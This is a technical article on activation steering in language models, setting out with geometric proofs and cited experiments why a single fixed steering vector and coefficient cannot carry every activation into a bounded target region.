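# Why one fixed steering vector cannot carry every activation into a bounded target region

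## Activations, steering vectors and coefficients

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, an engineer adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the model's internal numbers, called activations. This shifts the text towards a wanted behaviour, such as a warmer tone or more frequent refusals. In the simplest form, the engineer adds the same vector at the same strength for every prompt. The target is the set of activations at which the model shows the wanted behaviour and still writes coherent text. Using one vector for every activation is like telling a crowd scattered over a large square to walk forty paces north-east, when everyone has to finish inside one small room. Those who start in the right place arrive, but others stop short, walk too far or pass the room at the side. If the crowd is more spread out than the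 room is wide, no single direction and distance will bring everyone in. The analogy leaves open how much one vector can achieve and whether real models behave this way at all.

### Activations as points

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which combines it with information from earlier tokens and outputs a new list of the same length. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,200 activations in that model.

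Just as two numbers fix a point on a map and three fix a point in a room, 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but the arithmetic of ordinary geometry still applies. The length of a vector x, written ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the distance between two activations x and y is the length of their difference, ‖x − y‖. The dot product x · y is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

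Projection is the operation that matters most for steering. Take a direction u, meaning a vector of length 1. The dot product x · u measures how far along that direction the activation x lies, and it splits x into two parts:

x = (x · u)u + r

An activation x is the sum of a part along u and a remainder r perpendicular to u. In two dimensions, let x = (5, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8). The projection is 3, so the part along u is (1.8, 2.4) and the remainder is (3.2, −2.4), which has length 4. Adding 2u to x raises the projection from 3 to 5 and leaves the remainder unchanged. In 4,096 dimensions, too, adding any multiple of u changes only how far along u a point lies.

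*From Weights to Activations*, an overview of steering by Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), describes the linear representation hypothesis as the idea that models encode concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions in activation space. This is an empirical claim and does not follow from geometry alone. Braun separates a weak version, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, that all or nearly all of them are. He judges the strong version almost certainly false for current language models. He considers the weak version well supported because simple classifiers repeatedly find single vectors that predict sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, and pushing activations along those vectors changes the corresponding behaviour. Steering along one direction only requires the weak version to hold for the behaviour in question.

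### From contrasting examples to a vector

The most common way to find such a direction is to compare examples with and without the behaviour. One behaviour Braun tests is a preference for small immediate rewards. For example, a question offers ten dollars now or a hundred dollars after a week. The model processes the question twice, once with the letter for "ten dollars now" filled in as the answer and once with the other letter. Each time, the experimenter records the activation at the answer letter, here at layer 13. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives one difference vector. Braun averages 250 such vectors for each behaviour.

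Averaging the paired differences gives the same result as subtracting one average from the other, hence the name difference-in-means vector:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation over the examples with the behaviour and μ⁻ the mean over those without it. The examples need not come in pairs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares ways of controlling language models, used 144 examples for each concept, half responses that expressed the concept and half ordinary responses to separately chosen instructions. It also used the vector to detect concepts, scoring how strongly a concept is present by the dot product of the activation with v.

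Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved a sense in which this vector is the best available. Write d for the difference between the two activations of a contrasting pair, and d̄ for the average of d over all pairs. The aim is a single v that turns each negative activation into its positive partner with the smallest mean squared error. That error splits into two terms:

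average of ‖d − v‖² = average of ‖d − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − v‖²

The first term does not depend on v. The second is zero when v = d̄, the difference-in-means vector, so no other fixed shift does better on average. Im and Li add that this result does not guarantee anything for an individual sample. This is because the first term is the error that remains with the best v, and it is zero only if every pair differs by the same vector.

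The method took its present form in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), which introduced activation addition. This technique subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another, such as "Hate" from "Love", and adds the difference to the model's activations as it generates text. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single difference with an average over hundreds of prompt pairs. It was released in December 2023 and published at the ACL conference in August 2024.

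### The steering rule and its coefficient

Both methods apply the same rule:

x' = x + αv

In this rule, x is the model's original activation, v is the steering vector, the number α is the coefficient, and x' is the activation that the remaining layers receive instead of x. Steering moves the activation a distance of |α| × ‖v‖ in the direction of v, or in the opposite direction if α is negative. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at one layer and at every token position after the user's prompt, so the same shift applies to every token of an answer, whatever the prompt. In geometry, adding the same vector to every point is called a translation.

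How far a coefficient α moves an activation depends on the length of v. With an unscaled difference-in-means vector, α = 1 moves the mean of the negative examples exactly onto the mean of the positive ones. Wu and colleagues instead rescale v to length 1, so the size of α is the distance moved. A coefficient of 2 in one paper can therefore move an activation farther than a coefficient of 10 in another.

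No formula supplies the right α, so researchers try several. Turner and colleagues usually ran a grid search over coefficients between 3 and 20 and a range of layers, and they report that good settings are stable enough in practice that users don't need to search again for each use. Large coefficients can damage the output. In one failure they list, a vector for talking about weddings, used with a coefficient of 100, produced text that was still about weddings but no longer grammatical. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made answers worse, as judged by both another model and human readers, so they narrowed their range. Im and Li used a more formal procedure, testing 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 on a validation set (examples reserved for choosing settings) and then reporting results for the best value on different examples.

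For each concept, *AxBench* generates answers to ten instructions at each steering strength α. A language model grades every answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appears, whether the answer addresses the instruction, and whether the text is fluent. The overall grade is the harmonic mean of the three, which falls steeply when any one of them is low. The choice of α is therefore a compromise, because too weak a push lowers the concept grade and too strong a push lowers the other two. *AxBench* picks the α with the best average grade on half of the instructions and tests it on the other half. The same α applies to every prompt, including any for which a different value would have scored higher.

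### Directions from sparse autoencoders

A steering direction can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long fixed list. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the standard definition. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation of x:

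x ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

Each w is a fixed vector that gives the direction of one feature, each z is the strength of that feature in the activation, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of features used. It doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so someone has to label each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active.

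To steer, Jørgensen and Hansen fix the value of one feature, number f, at a chosen α, decode, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct in the first place. In that sum every term except the one for f cancels, which leaves

x' = x + (α − z_f)w_f

where z_f is the value that the feature had before the intervention. If the feature was inactive, z_f is zero and this is the steering rule again, with w_f in the place of v. If the feature was already active, the activation moves by a correspondingly smaller amount. So this procedure does adjust the distance to the starting point, though only along w_f and only as far as the encoder's reading of that one feature is right.

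Wu and colleagues found that SAE features steered worse than difference-in-means vectors. Jørgensen and Hansen dispute part of this. When they used labelled data to choose and label the features, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a light form of retraining, although it still trailed plain prompting. They also picked a separate strength for each feature from twenty values between 100 and 575, since they saw no reason why all features should need the same one. However, every prompt steered with a given feature still shares that feature's strength. Whether a direction comes from contrasting examples or from a decoder, it specifies which way to move an activation but not how far.

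### Describing how widely activations are scattered

Whether a set of activations fits into a bounded region depends on how the activations are spread. Projecting them onto a direction u gives a single number for each. The standard deviation of these numbers measures their typical distance from their mean. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, about 68 per cent of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95 per cent within two.

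A single standard deviation cannot describe the spread of a cloud of points in many dimensions, because the cloud can be long in one direction and thin in another. The covariance matrix, Σ, describes the spread in every direction. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. If the crowd in the square stands in a long queue from south-west to north-east, people further north also tend to be further east, so the entry for north and east is large and positive. The variance along any unit vector u is uᵀΣu, the matrix multiplied by u on both sides. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has nearly 17 million entries.

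A Gaussian cloud in many dimensions is oval, and its mean and covariance describe it completely. Nearly all its points can lie far from the mean even when the spread in each direction is small. For example, if the standard deviation is 1 along each of 4,096 independent directions, a typical point lies about 64 units from the mean, the square root of 4,096.

Actual activations need not form one such cloud. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) cover activation space with thousands of small Gaussian regions, each with its own centre and covariance.

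### Same direction, same distance

Steering with one v and one α assumes that all activations need to move in the same direction and by the same distance. Turner and colleagues explicitly state the first assumption as a hypothesis that the direction for a contrast such as love against hate stays approximately the same across a broad class of inputs. Under the second assumption, an activation already close to the wanted behaviour gets the same push as one far from it. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts this among the major limitations of contrastive activation addition, because the rule has no term for how much of the behaviour the model already shows. Braun lists the fixed strength as one possible reason why steering works on some prompts and fails on others, since the necessary strength may differ between samples.

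Both assumptions would hold exactly if every contrasting pair differed by the same vector, which is the idealised case Im and Li start from. In real data the difference varies from pair to pair, but this variation alone does not make the method fail. Because the target region has some width, one v and one α can work for different inputs as long as a shift that moves one activation into the region also moves the others into it.

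## What it means for a concept to occupy a bounded region

Whether one steering vector can move many activations into a target region depends on the region's shape. If the region has no far edge, activations cannot overshoot it, so an engineer can raise the coefficient until all of them are inside. The argument against a single fixed vector applies only when there is a limit on how far an activation can move.

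### Half-spaces, slabs, balls and cylinders

The table defines four simple shapes. The vector w is perpendicular to a flat boundary, b and c are thresholds, m is a centre and r is a radius. The operation P keeps only a vector's components along a few chosen directions. The table covers steering vectors v that have a positive dot product with w and, for the cylinder, point at least partly along the directions P keeps.

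| Region | Points x inside it | Is overshoot possible? | Is a sideways miss possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | w · x ≥ b | No | No |
| Slab | b ≤ w · x ≤ c | Yes | No |
| Ball | ‖x − m‖ ≤ r | Yes | Yes |
| Cylinder | ‖P(x − m)‖ ≤ r | Yes | Yes, if P keeps two or more directions |

A half-space is the shape that a simple linear classifier assumes when it labels every activation with w · x above b as positive. Steering changes the score w · x to w · x + α(w · v), so it raises the score of every activation by the same amount. An activation x reaches the boundary once α is at least (b − w · x)/(w · v). One coefficient therefore works for all inputs:

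α = the largest value of (b − w · x)/(w · v) over the inputs

The smallest α that brings every activation to the threshold b or beyond is finite whenever the source distribution is bounded, because the scores w · x then have a lower bound. Any larger α also works. The steering vector v doesn't have to point straight at the boundary, since a smaller positive w · v only means that α must be larger. Suppose three activations have scores of 3, 5 and −1, b is 10 and w · v is 1. They need coefficients of at least 7, 5 and 11, so α = 11 is enough for all three. A Gaussian source has no lowest score, so no finite α works for every possible activation, but a large enough α works for any chosen share below 100 per cent.

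Adding a far edge at a score of 14 turns the half-space into a slab. The same three activations can now use coefficients from 7 to 11, from 5 to 9, and from 11 to 15. The last two ranges do not overlap, so no single α brings all three into the slab, even though each activation can reach it with its own coefficient.

If the region is a ball, the part of the activation perpendicular to v also matters. Steering cannot change this part, so the activation moves along a line that passes the centre at a fixed distance d. If d is greater than the radius r, the line misses the ball and no coefficient can bring the activation inside. Otherwise, the line stays inside for a length of 2√(r² − d²). With a radius of 5, a line 3 units from the centre stays inside for 8 units, and a line 4 units away for only 6. An ellipsoid is a ball stretched by different amounts along perpendicular axes, so the length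 inside also depends on the line's direction.

A cylinder constrains activations in a few directions and leaves them unconstrained in the rest. If P keeps ten directions out of 4,096, membership depends on ten numbers, and the activation can vary without limit in the other 4,086 directions. The region is therefore unbounded as a whole, but it is bounded along each of the ten directions P keeps. If P keeps only one direction, the cylinder is a slab. Steering can still overshoot such a region, because overshoot only requires a far edge somewhere along v.

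### Concepts as clusters of activations

One reason to expect a far edge is that activations from similar texts lie close together. The model that Shafran and colleagues fit to activation space, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), starts from this idea. It treats each activation as the result of a random choice of one region, number k out of K, followed by a limited movement away from that region's centroid:

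x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the centroid, and the columns of Wₖ, called loadings, are a few local directions along which activations in this region tend to vary. The vector z gives how far x is from the centroid along each loading, and ε is independent noise in every coordinate. Each region is therefore a Gaussian cloud, long in the directions of its loadings and thin in the others. Ten loadings in 4,096 dimensions take about 41,000 numbers, far fewer than a full covariance matrix needs, which makes it practical to fit thousands of regions.

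To assign an activation to a region, Shafran and colleagues compute responsibilities, which are the probabilities that x came from each of the K regions:

responsibility of region k = πₖpₖ(x) / (π₁p₁(x) + … + π_Kp_K(x))

In this formula, pₖ(x) is the density of region k at the point x, and πₖ is the region's share of all activations. Two equally common regions with densities of 0.03 and 0.01 at x would have responsibilities of 0.75 and 0.25. A similar calculation gives the most plausible z. The result splits the activation into a position (the centroid) and an offset from it.

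Shafran and colleagues trained twelve such models on activations from two open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They used two layers from each, about a third and two thirds of the way through, and fitted 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions with ten loadings per region. They started each MFA from clusters that a standard algorithm found in 4 million activations. They then trained it on 100 million activations from The Pile, a large text collection, adjusting the centroids, loadings and noise together to make the data as probable as possible.

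Some of the resulting regions are narrow. One in Llama covers the word "National" in various contexts, and its loadings separate sports leagues from government committees. Others are broad, such as a region for film genres. When a language model labelled a sample of regions using typical passages from each, Gemma's regions tended to represent single words or patterns, especially as the number of regions grew. Llama's regions remained mostly thematic even when there were 32,000 of them.

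A concept can also extend over several regions. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the MFAs with 8,000 regions, found the three with the nearest centroids to each, and asked a language model how many of these neighbours shared the region's theme. At least one did for 61 per cent of the regions, at least two did for 36 per cent, and all three did for 20 per cent. Separate regions for happiness and surprise, for example, belong to a larger neighbourhood of emotions. The target for "emotion" would then be a group of ellipsoids, possibly with gaps between them. An activation moving along v could enter one, leave it and enter another, so its usable coefficients could form several separate ranges. An activation that passes through the happiness region and lands in the surprise region has overshot if the engineer's target was happiness, but not if it was emotion in general.

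These clusters have two weaknesses as evidence that a concept's region has edges. An MFA fits Gaussian clouds to any data, even data that form one continuous sheet, and a Gaussian has no edge until someone chooses a cut-off. The clusters also show only where activations from ordinary text lie, not whether the behaviour stops outside them, and steering often moves activations to places that ordinary text never reaches.

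Intervening on the model gives a better test of whether position matters. Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from a benchmark for finding where a model stores a given variable. RAVEL concerns an entity's continent, country and language, and MCQA concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For each task, a learned mask selects a few parts of the MFA, and the score depends on whether changing only these parts changes the model's answers in the right way. On Gemma-2-2B, the full MFA scored about 86 for continent, 64 for language and 60 for country. Restricting the mask to centroids gave 86, 64 and 59, so the offsets contributed almost nothing. But on MCQA, the same restriction cut the score from 80 to 39 per cent.

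The region an activation occupies is thus enough to identify the continent but not the position of an answer, which depends largely on variation inside regions. A target region for answer position would have to cut across the clusters, more like a slab than a ball. The RAVEL result shows that regions carry information about continents, but not that this information disappears once an activation leaves its region.

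### How a strong push damages text

Even if a concept has no far edge of its own, requiring the text to be coherent can supply one. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses how the output changes as α grows. Its theory covers difference-in-means vectors in a much simplified language model, in which each prompt has a freely chosen activation, one matrix turns this activation into a score for every possible next token, and each concept is a separate group of tokens. The theory also assumes that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

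Under these assumptions, steering multiplies the original probability p(z) of each token z by a factor that grows or shrinks exponentially with α:

new probability of z ∝ p(z) × e^(αM(z))

The sign ∝ means the results must still be divided by their sum to add up to 1. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after prompts with the concept, minus its average after prompts without the concept.

In an invented example with three tokens, "joyful" starts with a probability of 1 per cent, "happy" with 10 per cent and "table" with 89 per cent, and their values of M are 2, 1 and 0. Steering towards joy at α = 2 changes the probabilities to 25, 34 and 41 per cent. At α = 3 they are 58, 29 and 13 per cent, and at α = 5 "joyful" has 93 per cent and "happy" only 6. The probability of "happy" rises and then falls, although it is a word for joy, while the combined probability of the two joy words rises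 from 11 per cent to more than 99.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that both patterns hold generally in their model. As α increases, the probability of each token peaks once, except for tokens with the highest or lowest M. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. The total probability of the target concept always rises, following an S-shaped curve. The target would therefore behave like a half-space if it were defined only by the presence of the concept. But when α is large, the output is limited to a few distinct words.

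They also calculate the effect on cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. For small α, cross-entropy increases in proportion to α², with a factor that depends on how much M varies between likely tokens. There is no term proportional to α, so even a slight push in either direction makes the average prediction worse.

In actual transformers, the architecture behind current language models, every steering direction v provably leads out of the region of useful text eventually. The proof relies on the fact that these models rescale activations to a standard length before using them. As α grows, αv becomes much larger than the original activation x, so after rescaling almost nothing but the direction of v remains. The next-token probabilities then approach the same values for every prompt, and the model can no longer answer questions. The proof doesn't establish how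 large α must be for this to happen.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven models and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and coding, and the results mostly agreed with it. At each steering strength α, they sampled 32 continuations of each of twelve prompts and had another language model judge whether the concept was present. The share of texts with the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve as α increased. It sometimes deviated because punctuation marks became the most likely next tokens and the text broke down. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, rose on both sides of α = 0 and levelled off at large values.

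The output degrades gradually, so the far edge of the target region depends on how much degradation a user accepts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend searching only between 0 and the largest steering strength α at which the output has not clearly degenerated. Within that range, they suggest choosing the α that makes the concept most frequent while keeping cross-entropy below a set limit. In their theory, the peaks also occur at different values of α for different prompts, so the useful range may differ between inputs.

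### Pushes longer than the measured gap

In an experiment on factual recall, the pushes that worked best were much longer than the distance to the typical activation with the wanted behaviour. Such pushes should have failed if the region's far edge lay just beyond that activation. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) retrained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on question-answer pairs. They trained one version of each model only on facts it could already recall, and another only on facts that were new to it. Training on new facts damaged the recall of old ones. Llama answered 33.3 per cent of the evaluation questions correctly after training on known facts, but only 17.8 per cent after training on new ones.

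They then steered the damaged models at the middle layer, along one sparse autoencoder direction at a time, and searched for the coefficient that gave the highest accuracy. The best direction brought Llama's accuracy back to 23.8 per cent. For comparison, they measured the distance between the mean activations of the damaged and healthier versions, which was 2.03 in Llama. The best pushes in Llama were 3.89 to 7.78 long. Over twelve directions in the three models, the best pushes were 1.93 to 4.09 times as long as the distance between the means.

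Dimakopoulos and colleagues suggest that a range of mid-layer activations leads to the same answers because later layers correct for imprecise pushes. Their best coefficients lay between 0.35 and 0.75, although roughly 0.2 would have matched the distance between the means in all three models. They attribute the excess length to their unit of strength, which they had calibrated on a different dataset. But their search included 0.2, so the unit cannot explain why longer pushes gave better results.

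The ratios compare only lengths. A direction from a sparse autoencoder need not point from one mean to the other, so a push four times as long doesn't place the activation four times as far along that path. Accuracy on short factual questions also wouldn't reveal damage to longer texts. When Dimakopoulos and colleagues plotted the gain against α for models at an early stage of retraining, each curve still had a single peak, after which stronger pushes helped less. In the main experiment, three of the twelve best coefficients were 0.75, the highest value in the search, so even stronger pushes might have worked better in those cases. The distance between two means is therefore a poor guide to where the target's far edge lies, and the target can be considerably longer than that distance suggests.

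### Looking for edges by perturbing activations

Another way to find a region's edge is to move an activation in small steps and record when the output changes. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) did this with GPT-2 in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. When they pushed a real activation in a random direction, the output hardly changed at first, whereas it changed immediately if they started from a random point. They call the area of little change around real activations a "plateau".

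Later experiments mixed two real activations in varying proportions. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differ in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They replaced the activation after the first layer with mixtures of the two prompts' activations and measured the output at 50 points between them. For dissimilar prompts, the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. For similar prompts, such as a pair in which a dusty book gives off a cloud of "mist" or "dust", the output changed at a steady rate, which Janiak and colleagues take as a sign that both activations lie in one stable region.

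The jumps develop during training. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, Janiak and colleagues found that the curves were almost straight in untrained models and that the jumps grew sharper with more training and in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. They also coloured two-dimensional slices through three activations according to the output at each point. The slices showed smooth gradients early in training and patches of solid colour with distinct borders later. They report similar results in several other model families, with Gemma as an exception.

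Stable regions resemble bounded target regions, but a stable region is defined by the model making almost the same next-token prediction throughout it, which is narrower than a behaviour. A cheerful tone or a refusal is compatible with many different next tokens, so its target region would probably contain many stable regions, and an activation could cross several of their borders without leaving the target. A jump in the prediction between two prompts also shows a border in only one direction, which doesn't establish that the region is closed on all sides.

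Steering at a later layer also makes the edges softer. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found that each layer of GPT-2 Large flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the border between them, so the output changed more abruptly when an altered activation had more layers left to pass through. When they froze the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, the plateaus disappeared. Freezing the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, made little difference. Steering usually happens in the middle of a model, where fewer layers remain to sharpen an edge than in most of these experiments. In one model, Janiak and colleagues found that changes made after layer 7 gave smoother curves than changes made after layer 1, though still with a clear jump.

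An artificial activation can be statistically similar to real ones without lying on a plateau. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder directions and matched some of the statistical and geometric properties of real ones. These activations behaved more like real ones than cruder mixtures did, but they had no plateaus around them. A steered activation is also artificial, so it may be more fragile than its closeness to real activations suggests.

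Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, came closest to measuring the shape of an edge. They turned an activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length constant, and recorded the angle at which a late layer's response crossed a threshold. Repeating this for mixtures of two directions traces part of a curve around the starting point. They described it with the equation

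aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

Here a and b are the distances moved in the two directions, each divided by the distance that reaches the threshold on its own. With p = 2 the curve is an ellipse, and with larger p it bulges outwards towards a rectangle.

For random directions, p was close to 2. For directions from contrasting prompts, such as wealth and gender, the median over 318 pairs in Gemma-2-9B was 2.3, and five other models also gave values above 2. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two directions can go only about 5 per cent farther before reaching the edge than it could if the edge were an ellipse. An ellipsoid is therefore a fair approximation to the edge in the planes that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested.

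However, this curve surrounds the activation before steering, so it describes the region that steering has to leave, not the target it has to reach. The method also guarantees an edge in both directions, because it sets the threshold at half of the smaller of the two maximum responses. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one common threshold for all directions, but dropped it because some directions never reached it and others crossed it after a very small turn. When they measured the response by the change in next-token probabilities, the most and least sensitive directions differed by a factor of up to about 70. Measured against a common threshold, stable regions therefore look more like cylinders than spheres, with a nearby edge in some directions and none within reach in others.

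## When one translation can carry a whole set of points into a region

A fixed steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, so it can carry them all into a target region only if the whole source set fits inside that region without being turned or shrunk. Geometers have long studied when one set fits inside another in this way, and they have proved theorems that answer most of the question. Below, S is the set of source activations, T is the target region, and v is the steering vector multiplied by its coefficient.

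### The premises and the proof

The argument against a single fixed vector has four premises:

1. Steering adds the same vector v to every activation in S.
2. Steering succeeds on an input only if the steered activation lies in T.
3. T is bounded along some direction u. Its width in that direction, the distance from its near edge to its far edge, is w.
4. S is wider than T along u. It contains two activations, a and b, whose projections onto u differ by more than w.

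Conclusion: whatever v is, steering fails on at least one activation in S.

To prove this, compare a and b after steering. They have become a + v and b + v, and the difference between them is

(a + v) − (b + v) = a − b

Adding v shifts both projections by the same amount, so they still differ by more than w. But the projections of any two points in T differ by at most w, so a + v and b + v cannot both lie in T.

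The proof holds for every v, whether it comes from averaged examples, a sparse autoencoder or training, so a better method of finding vectors doesn't avoid the problem. It also holds for targets of any shape. If T consists of several separate ellipsoids, w is the distance along u from the near edge of the first to the far edge of the last, and the gaps between them make it harder to move every activation into T. The direction u doesn't have to be the steering direction. If S is too wide to fit in T at right angles to v, at least one activation lands outside T whatever the coefficient.

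The first premise describes the method, and the second defines success. The third and fourth are claims about real models, which geometry cannot settle, and the third does not hold for a half-space.

### Three starting points on a line

Suppose activations are single numbers, three of them start at −3, 0 and 3, and the target runs from 9 to 11. A shift of 10 moves them to 7, 10 and 13. The first falls 2 short of the target, the second lands at its centre, and the third overshoots it by 2.

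No single shift brings more than one of the three activations into the target region. The activation at −3 needs a shift between 12 and 14, the one at 0 between 9 and 11, and the one at 3 between 6 and 8, and these ranges don't overlap. For example, raising the shift from 10 to 13 brings the activation at −3 into the region but moves the one at 0 out of it.

### The set of all vectors that work

The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions if regions of vectors replace the three ranges. The steered activation x + v lies in T exactly when v lies in T − x, which is a copy of T shifted by −x. A vector works for all inputs exactly when it lies in every one of these copies. Their common part is the erosion of T by S:

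T ⊖ S = the set of all v such that x + v is in T for every x in S

*Minkowski Operations of Sets with Application to Robot Localization* (2017) defines the same set under the name Minkowski difference. The term "erosion" comes from image processing, where the operation wears a shape away from its edges. For example, eroding a square of side 10 by a disc of radius 2 leaves a square of side 6, because the disc's centre must stay at least 2 units from each side. No single vector works if the erosion is empty, and the smaller a non-empty erosion is, the more precisely an engineer must choose the vector.

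On a line, when the target T is an interval, the length of the erosion is the width of T minus the width of S. For example, if the activations span −1 to 1 and the target spans 8 to 12, every shift from 9 to 11 works, so the erosion has length 2. If both widths were 2, exactly one shift would work. In the example with three starting points, S is 6 wide and T is 2 wide, so no shift works.

Adding an activation to S can shrink the erosion but never enlarge it, because v must then lie in one more shifted copy of T. Testing more prompts can therefore rule out a vector that worked on the first hundred, but it cannot make a vector that failed on any of them work for the whole set.

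If T is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, then the erosion is also convex, because it is an intersection of shifted copies of T. So if two vectors each carry every input into T, every vector on the line segment between them does too. For a fixed steering direction, the coefficients that work for all inputs therefore form a single interval.

When T is a ball with centre m and radius r, the steered activation x + v lies in T exactly when x lies within r of m − v. So a single vector can carry all of S into T exactly when some ball of radius r contains S.

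### Why comparing widths is not enough

The proof shows that one translation can carry S into T only if S is no wider than T in any direction. This condition is also sufficient on a line when the target is an interval, but not in two or more dimensions.

An equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 is at most 1 wide in every direction, and a disc of diameter 1 is exactly 1 wide in every direction, so the triangle passes the width test, but it doesn't fit in the disc. Two corners that are 1 apart fit only at opposite ends of a diameter, so all three sides would have to pass through the disc's centre, which is impossible because the sides have no common point. The smallest circle around the triangle has a radius of 1/√3, or about 0.577, as *Towards the mathematical foundation of the minimum enclosing ball and related problems* (2024) confirms, while the disc's radius is 0.5.

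Looking at single edges shows what the width test misses. Write h_S(u) for the largest projection of any point of S onto u, and h_T(u) for the largest projection of any point of T. If T is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex, v works for all inputs exactly when

h_S(u) + v · u ≤ h_T(u) for every direction u

*Containment and inscribed simplices* (Klain, 2009) uses the same comparison of edges to decide whether one convex set contains another. Adding the inequality for u to the one for −u gives the width condition, because v · u and v · (−u) cancel. The width test therefore shows that some shift satisfies both inequalities for each pair of opposite edges, but not that a single shift satisfies all pairs at once.

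The triangle is also a small case of something common in high dimensions. Jung's theorem, which *A note on diameter-Ramsey sets* (2017) states in this form, concerns a set in d dimensions whose farthest points are a distance D apart. Such a set always fits into a ball of radius

D × √(d / (2d + 2))

This radius is 0.5 D on a line, 0.577 D in the plane and about 0.707 D in thousands of dimensions. The corners of a regular simplex are one set that needs the full radius. A regular simplex extends the equilateral triangle and regular tetrahedron to higher dimensions, with all its corners equally far apart.

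Independent random points in high dimensions come close to this arrangement. In the earlier example of a Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions, a typical point lies about 64 units from the mean, and two independent points lie about 90 units apart. A ball of diameter 100 can hold almost any pair, but a few hundred points together need a diameter of about 128. An experiment that compares activations from such a source only in pairs would therefore considerably underestimate how large the target has to be.

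Klain (2009), in *If you can hide behind it, can you hide inside it?*, notes that comparing widths is enough to decide whether a translation can carry the source into the target when both sets are symmetric about a centre, because aligning the centres puts half of each width on either side. It is also enough when the target is a box or a slanted box (a parallelotope), whatever the shape of the source, because only the widths between opposite faces matter. Klain proves that parallelotopes are the only bounded convex targets for which the width test is reliable for every source. So for any convex target with a smooth boundary, such as an ellipsoid, some source is no wider than the target in any direction and still doesn't fit.

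### How many inputs are needed to show a failure

If no single vector works for a set of a thousand prompts, Helly's theorem limits how many of them an experimenter needs to prove it. By the theorem, if every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions have a point in common, then some point lies in all the sets.

On a line, convex sets are intervals and d + 1 is 2. Suppose every two intervals overlap. Then the interval that starts farthest to the right overlaps the one that ends farthest to the left, so the first starts before the second ends. Any point between that start and end lies in every interval. For steering on a line, each activation's interval is the set of shifts that carry it into the target region. If no single shift works for all the activations, there is at least one pair for which no single shift works.

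In the earlier example, the activation at −3 rules out all shifts below 12, and the activation at 3 rules out all shifts above 8, so no single shift can carry both into the target. When the target is an interval, only the lowest and highest activations need checking, because any shift that carries both into the target also carries every activation between them.

*Shortest billiard trajectories* (Bezdek and Bezdek, 2011) uses Helly's theorem to show that, in d dimensions, a finite set of points fits into some translated copy of a convex region exactly when every d + 1 of the points do. Moving the region over the points is equivalent to moving the points into the region by the opposite shift. In the plane, this means checking every three points. Checking pairs would not be enough, because any two corners of the triangle fit into the disc but all three do not. In 4,096 dimensions, it can take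 as many as 4,097 activations to show that no single shift works.

Klain shows that, for bounded, closed convex sets, a set passes the width test in every direction exactly when each pair of its points can be translated into the target separately. Passing the test therefore guarantees that one translation carries the whole set into the target only where Helly's number is two.

That high number applies when the engineer can choose any direction. Usually the direction is already fixed and only the coefficient can vary. A straight line crosses a convex region in one unbroken stretch, so the coefficients that move a given activation into the region form a single interval, and the problem becomes one-dimensional. If no coefficient works for every prompt, one or two prompts are enough to show it, however many dimensions the activations have. Either two prompts conflict, for example because one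 needs a coefficient of at least 7 and the other needs at most 5, or a single prompt's line misses the region altogether.

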